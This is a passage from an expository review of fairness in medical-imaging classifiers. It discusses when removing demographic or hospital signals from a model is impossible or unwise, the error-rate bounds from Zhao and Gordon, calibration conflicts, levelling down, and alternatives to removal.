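Like Yang and colleagues, Askari and Golnari found that weakening the encoding of age narrows the age gap. Their erasure experiment doesn't show whether this holds in new hospitals, because the training and test patients both came from CheXpert. They also fitted the erasure to all the patients, including those in the test set. They present it as a way to study the models, not as a correction ready for clinical use.

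*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) argues that DANN has the wrong goal. If the disease is more common in one group, features that look the same in both groups must produce unequal error rates, whereas CDANN's goal is compatible with equal ones. In a dataset for predicting income, aiming for DANN's goal widened the gap in error rates from 28 to 40 points and lowered AUROC from 0.89 to 0.79. Aiming for CDANN's goal narrowed the gap to 8 points, with an AUROC of 0.86. But in a dataset on crime, both approaches widened the gap from 20 to 28 points.

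This seems to contradict the finding that DANN was fairest at outside hospitals. Parikh and colleagues offer the explanation that most well-known methods failed to remove the demographic information when tested, so earlier studies may have seen the benefits of mildly constraining the network rather than of removal. The benchmark by Müller and Berens is consistent with this, since sex could still be recovered from 69% of the X-rays after adversarial training. If the explanation is right, a stronger version of DANN that did remove the information could widen the gaps in missed disease.

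## When is removal impossible or unwise?

Removal can fail because of what the data contain or because of the goal a developer sets. A better training method cannot fix either problem.

### Every ill patient from one hospital

Suppose a training set looks like this:

| | Ill | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 100 | 0 |
| Hospital B | 0 | 100 |

Suppose also that some feature averages 5 in A's images and 3 in B's. All the data can tell us is that

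disease effect + hospital effect = 2

The data fit equally well whether the difference comes from the disease, the scanner or any mix of the two. A million more patients from the same two groups would make the estimated difference of 2 more precise, but wouldn't show how much of it comes from each. ComBat, which Carretero and colleagues tested up to this extreme, can't solve the problem, and an internal test won't reveal it. *Batch Effect Confounding Leads to Strong Bias in Performance Estimates* describes the same failure of internal testing for classifiers built on gene measurements. *Transformation, normalization and batch effect in the analysis of mass spectrometry data* (2016) describes a case-control study in which perfect confounding made 25 of 34 laboratory batches useless for comparing patients with controls.

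Data from healthy patients at A would make it possible to separate the hospital effect from the disease effect. If the feature averages 4.5 in their images, the hospital effect is 4.5 − 3 = 1.5 and the disease effect is 0.5. This assumes that A's scanner shifts ill and healthy patients' images by the same amount, which nobody can check without ill patients from B as well.

Another solution is to scan the same volunteers, who need not be ill, at both hospitals. Bridgeford, Powell and colleagues (2025), in *When no answer is better than a wrong answer*, recommend this design for brain imaging, provided that people's condition doesn't change between scans or the order of the scans is random.

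Unlabelled images can help too, if hospital and disease don't match perfectly in them. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) trains several classifiers that all fit the training labels but disagree about the unlabelled images, then uses a few new labels to choose between them. Its tests on real data used birds, faces and text, so its value for medical images is unproven.

Without new data, a developer has to rely on an assumption. Jabbour and colleagues assumed that features learned from pneumonia would also work for heart failure. This assumption is medically reasonable, but the skewed heart-failure data could not have confirmed it.

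### Hospitals with different patients

Even when no cell is empty, hospitals may have too few comparable patients. Bridgeford and colleagues tried to match people on age, sex and continent in each of the 351 possible pairs of 27 brain-imaging datasets. In 242 pairs, fewer than 30 people remained after matching. One dataset contained only women and another only men, with no overlap in age.

ComBat still produces a correction in such cases, usually by extending a straight line from the ages a site scanned to the ages it didn't. In Bridgeford and colleagues' simulations, this worked when the true relation with age was linear, but it left the sites about as different as before when the relation was curved and the ages hardly overlapped. The team's own version excludes people without a match and returns no result if too few remain.

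Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues (2026), in *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data*, prove a further limit for health records that should also apply to image features. Suppose a feature marks a lung as abnormal, and 20% of the patients with this feature die at hospital A but only 10% at hospital B. One explanation is that A treats them worse. Another is that 30% of severe cases and 5% of mild ones die at both hospitals, and severe cases make up 60% of A's abnormal lungs but 20% of B's:

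A: 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 5% = 20%

B: 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%

The same records could arise whether or not the underlying biology differs between hospitals. A relation may therefore change between hospitals even though the biology is the same. It may also stay the same when the biology differs, because two differences can cancel out. This weakens the case for methods such as invariant risk minimization (IRM), which treat stability across hospitals as a sign of a true cause. Shahin and colleagues show that extra measurements can determine which explanation is correct. One such measurement is a test that captures everything about the patient's condition that affects the outcome, using the same assay at every hospital.

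### The cost of hiding the group

DANN and similar methods aim for predictions that are independent of the patient's group. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves that if a model achieves this, the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference in prevalence. With prevalences of 30% and 2%, the sum is at least 28%.

The proof is short. If a share p of a group is ill and the model flags a share q, then at least |p − q| of the group must have the wrong result, even if the model chooses whom to flag as well as possible. Independence means that q is the same in both groups, so

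sum of error rates ≥ |0.30 − q| + |q − 0.02| ≥ 0.28

The last step holds because going from 0.30 to 0.02 by way of q can't be shorter than going directly. The table shows what happens when a model that could detect the disease perfectly must flag the same share of each group.

| Share flagged in each group | Errors, 30% prevalence | Errors, 2% prevalence | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 2% | 32% |
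| 2% | 28% | 0% | 28% |
| 16% | 14% | 14% | 28% |
| 30% | 0% | 28% | 28% |

Whatever share of patients the model flags, at least one group has an error rate of 14% or more. The lowest possible sum of the two groups' error rates is only four points below that of a model that labels everyone healthy. In the second row, the model misses 28 of every 30 ill patients in one group and none in the other, which few people would call fair.

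If the groups' features still differ, the minimum sum of the groups' error rates is lower. In *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019) calculate this minimum as the difference in prevalence minus the remaining distance between the groups' features, measured from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). With a prevalence difference of 0.28 and a distance of 0.10, the error rates must add up to at least 0.18. An adversarial method that only partly removes the group differences can therefore reduce accuracy less than one that removes them fully, as Parikh and colleagues suspected.

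The bound is a minimum for the sum of the two groups' error rates, and it doesn't add to existing errors. For fluid around the lungs in CheXpert, with prevalences of 41% and 33%, the minimum is only 0.08. A model that misclassifies 20% of each group is already far above that, so the bound doesn't show that independence would make it less accurate. The bound matters much more for hospital signals. Pneumonia prevalence was 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at the NIH, so the error rates would have to add up to at least 0.33.

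### Independence within each diagnosis

CDANN requires independence only among patients with the same diagnosis. A model could then flag 90% of the ill and 20% of the healthy in each group, which is 41% of everyone in the first group and 21% in the second. Because the share flagged can vary with prevalence, the lower bound falls to zero, and a perfect detector meets the condition.

A bound of zero doesn't make a model accurate, since a model that flags half of all patients at random also meets the condition. Zhao and colleagues prove that the groups' combined error is small if the false negative and false positive rates are also low. They therefore train the model to reduce the sum of these two rates, which gives ill and healthy patients equal weight however rare the disease is. On one unbalanced dataset, only their method made accuracy equal across groups, but it also reduced accuracy.

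The approach also needs a correct diagnosis and a recorded group for every training patient, and enough ill patients in each group to compare. In the two-hospital example, Hospital B has only 20 ill patients.

### Equal error rates or calibration

Equal error rates have a cost of their own. Take 1,000 patients from each group and the same model, which flags 90% of the ill and 20% of the healthy:

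| Prevalence | Ill patients flagged | Healthy patients flagged | Flagged patients who are ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 270 | 140 | 66% |
| 2% | 18 | 196 | 8% |

Zhao and Gordon cite Chouldechova's proof that when prevalence differs between two groups but error rates are equal, a positive result from an imperfect yes-or-no model is more likely to be correct in the group with higher prevalence. The same result can therefore mean a probable illness in one group and a probable false alarm in the other.

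Kleinberg and colleagues found a similar conflict for risk scores. Suppose the scores of ill patients have the same average, m₁, in both groups, and those of healthy patients have the same average, m₀. If the model is calibrated within a group, the average score there equals the prevalence p:

p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀ = p

Rearranging gives

p / (1 − p) = m₀ / (1 − m₁)

The right-hand side is the same for both groups, but the left-hand side is 0.43 when prevalence is 30% and 0.02 when it is 2%. Only a perfect model, with m₁ = 1 and m₀ = 0, avoids the contradiction. This conflict is a likely reason Yang and colleagues' fairer models had larger differences in calibration between groups.

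The conflict is milder when the groups' prevalences are close. At prevalences of 41% and 33%, the same error rates would mean that 76% and 69% of flagged patients were ill. The conflict also concerns the scores more than the decisions. Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023) point out in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* that groups can have equal error rates without equal score distributions. A hospital could keep calibrated scores and use a separate threshold for each group to equalise the share of ill patients missed.

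### When the group carries medical information

Whether a developer should remove a demographic signal depends on why it predicts the disease. *No Fair Lunch* sets out pairs of cases that look the same in the data:

| Pattern in the data | A link worth keeping | A link worth removing |
|---|---|---|
| Disease is more common in one group | Age raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease | Unequal access to skin clinics affects which patients enter the data |
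| Disease looks different in one group | Breast density differs between men and women | Doctors in some places refer patients for ultrasound at a later stage |

No algorithm can distinguish the two columns using only the images and labels. The paper's rule of thumb is to imagine an unbiased clinic and ask whether the link would still exist there. Answering this takes medical knowledge and sometimes ethical judgement.

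If the link between a patient's group and the diagnosis persists in new data, removing group information from a model can't improve its performance and may reduce it. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* for test data that match the training data. They assume that standard training encodes the group only if the group helps to predict the label, so removal either has nothing to remove or discards useful information. Real networks don't fully meet this assumption, since Glocker and colleagues could recover race even from a network with random weights. But removing information that the model didn't use for the diagnosis wouldn't help either.

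The team also trained 660 models on X-rays, skin images and eye scans. When the test data matched the training data, adversarial removal left accuracy unchanged or lowered it. It did the most harm when the group was hard to recognise from the image, possibly because disease and group features are harder to separate in those cases. The team then added biases to the training data and tested on unaltered data. Removal helped the disadvantaged group only when the bias changed how the disease looked and the group was easy to recognise. It helped little when the bias was a difference between groups in disease prevalence or labelling.

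Müller and Berens, by contrast, saw large gains when they removed a link between sex and the prevalence of fluid, but the link in their study was so strong that standard training left much more room for improvement.

Petersen and colleagues conclude that hiding patients' group from the model is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness. One of their arguments concerns severity. Suppose most ill patients in one group have mild disease and most in the other have severe disease. To make ill patients' features look the same in both groups, the network has to give some mild cases in one group the same features as severe cases in the other. Patients with the same disease then get different scores because of their group, which the method was meant to prevent. Similarly, if fat or breast tissue obscures the disease in one group, the model should be less confident about those patients, but the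 method forces it to be equally confident about everyone.

Another definition of fairness is that changing only the patient's sex should not change the diagnosis. Petersen and colleagues doubt that anyone can apply this to an X-ray, because it is unclear whether the imagined patient should keep the same torso shape, organ size and body-mass index.

They even see a possible advantage in demographic encoding. A network might learn the bodily traits that matter for a disease on a continuous scale, which could suit mixed-race or nonbinary patients better than fixed categories on a form. They call this view highly idealised, and there is little evidence for it.

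### Making results worse for everyone

A developer can close a fairness gap by harming the group that was doing better. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down. They imagine a model that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases in Black patients than in White ones. The developer first flags more of the Black patients about whom the model is unsure, which catches more cancers but also causes some false alarms. A gap remains even when any more false alarms would be unacceptable. The developer can still close it by no longer flagging some of the White patients, but then more White patients with cancer go untreated and no Black patient benefits.

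This happens because a fairness gap measures only the difference between groups, so miss rates of 10% and 10% have the same gap as 30% and 30%. The way to close the gap with the smallest loss of overall accuracy is to change the least certain diagnoses in both groups, from negative to positive in one and from positive to negative in the other. Mittelstadt and colleagues saw this pattern when they ran standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits. Those examples use income and credit data, but Mittelstadt and colleagues also cite a computer vision study in which most fairness methods lowered the average detection rate in every group.

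Their objection applies only to losses that help nobody. If a hospital can offer only 100 follow-up scans, giving more to one group means fewer for another, and that may be justified.

*Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) notes that levelling down may violate the medical duty to do no harm, and calls it an unsolved problem. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rates instead of equal ones, such as detecting at least 85% of the ill patients in every group. A developer can't meet that target by making a model worse. The model may still miss the target if the disease is hard to see in one group, but the shortfall would then be visible.

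### The case for removal

Supporters of removal reply that a signal that helps at one hospital may mislead at another. The sign of disease from the discussion of IRM, for example, appears in 80% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones. The training hospital has equal numbers of young and old patients, and 2% of the young and 30% of the old are ill. For a young patient with the sign, a model that uses age gives a risk of 14%, which is correct there, while a model that ignores age gives 60%.

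Suppose another hospital sees young people only when a doctor has referred them, so 20% of its young patients are ill. The true risk for a young patient with the sign is then 67%. At a threshold of 30%, the model that uses age clears this patient, but the model that ignores age does not.

The proof by Jones and colleagues doesn't contradict this, because it covers only test data that match the training data. The best evidence that such reversals matter in practice comes from Yang and colleagues, who found that models that encoded less about the patient's group had smaller fairness gaps at other hospitals on average. That finding rests on few sites. Petersen and colleagues object mainly to strict independence and accept that it may be useful to discourage a network from encoding the group more strongly than it needs to, so the two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

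### Alternatives to removal

A developer can give the model the patient's age or sex as an explicit input alongside the image. *No Fair Lunch* compares this to the way doctors routinely take risk factors into account. An explicit input also makes the attribute's effect easier to inspect and change, but it doesn't stop the network from also reading age or sex from the image. A doctor who then adjusts for age will count it twice. Race is harder to justify as an input than age, because its categories are social. Runquist offers health systems criteria for deciding when to keep race or ancestry in a model.

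Another option is to adjust the model to each hospital. If only prevalence has changed, the correction is simple:

New odds = old odds × (odds of disease in the group here / odds of disease in the group in training)

For the young patient above, the old odds are 0.163. Prevalence among the young has risen from 2% to 20%, so their odds of disease have risen from 0.0204 to 0.25, a factor of 12.25. Multiplying the old odds by this factor gives 2.0, or a risk of 67%, which is correct. The correction works only if the hospital knows how common the disease is in each group of its own patients, and if the sign is as frequent among ill patients, and among healthy ones, as it was in training. It doesn't change the ranking within each group, so it can't fix a model that treats scanner features as signs of disease.

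Better data can help in more situations but take longer to get. Petersen and colleagues consider targeted data collection, simple balancing and checks for biased labels among the most promising ways to help groups for whom a model works poorly. According to *No Fair Lunch*, it is unclear whether anything except better data can generally fix an unfair difference in how a disease looks. The benefit depends on which patients the developer adds. In the table at the start of this section, a few dozen more healthy patients from A could help separate disease from hospital, but another 1,000 ill ones would not.
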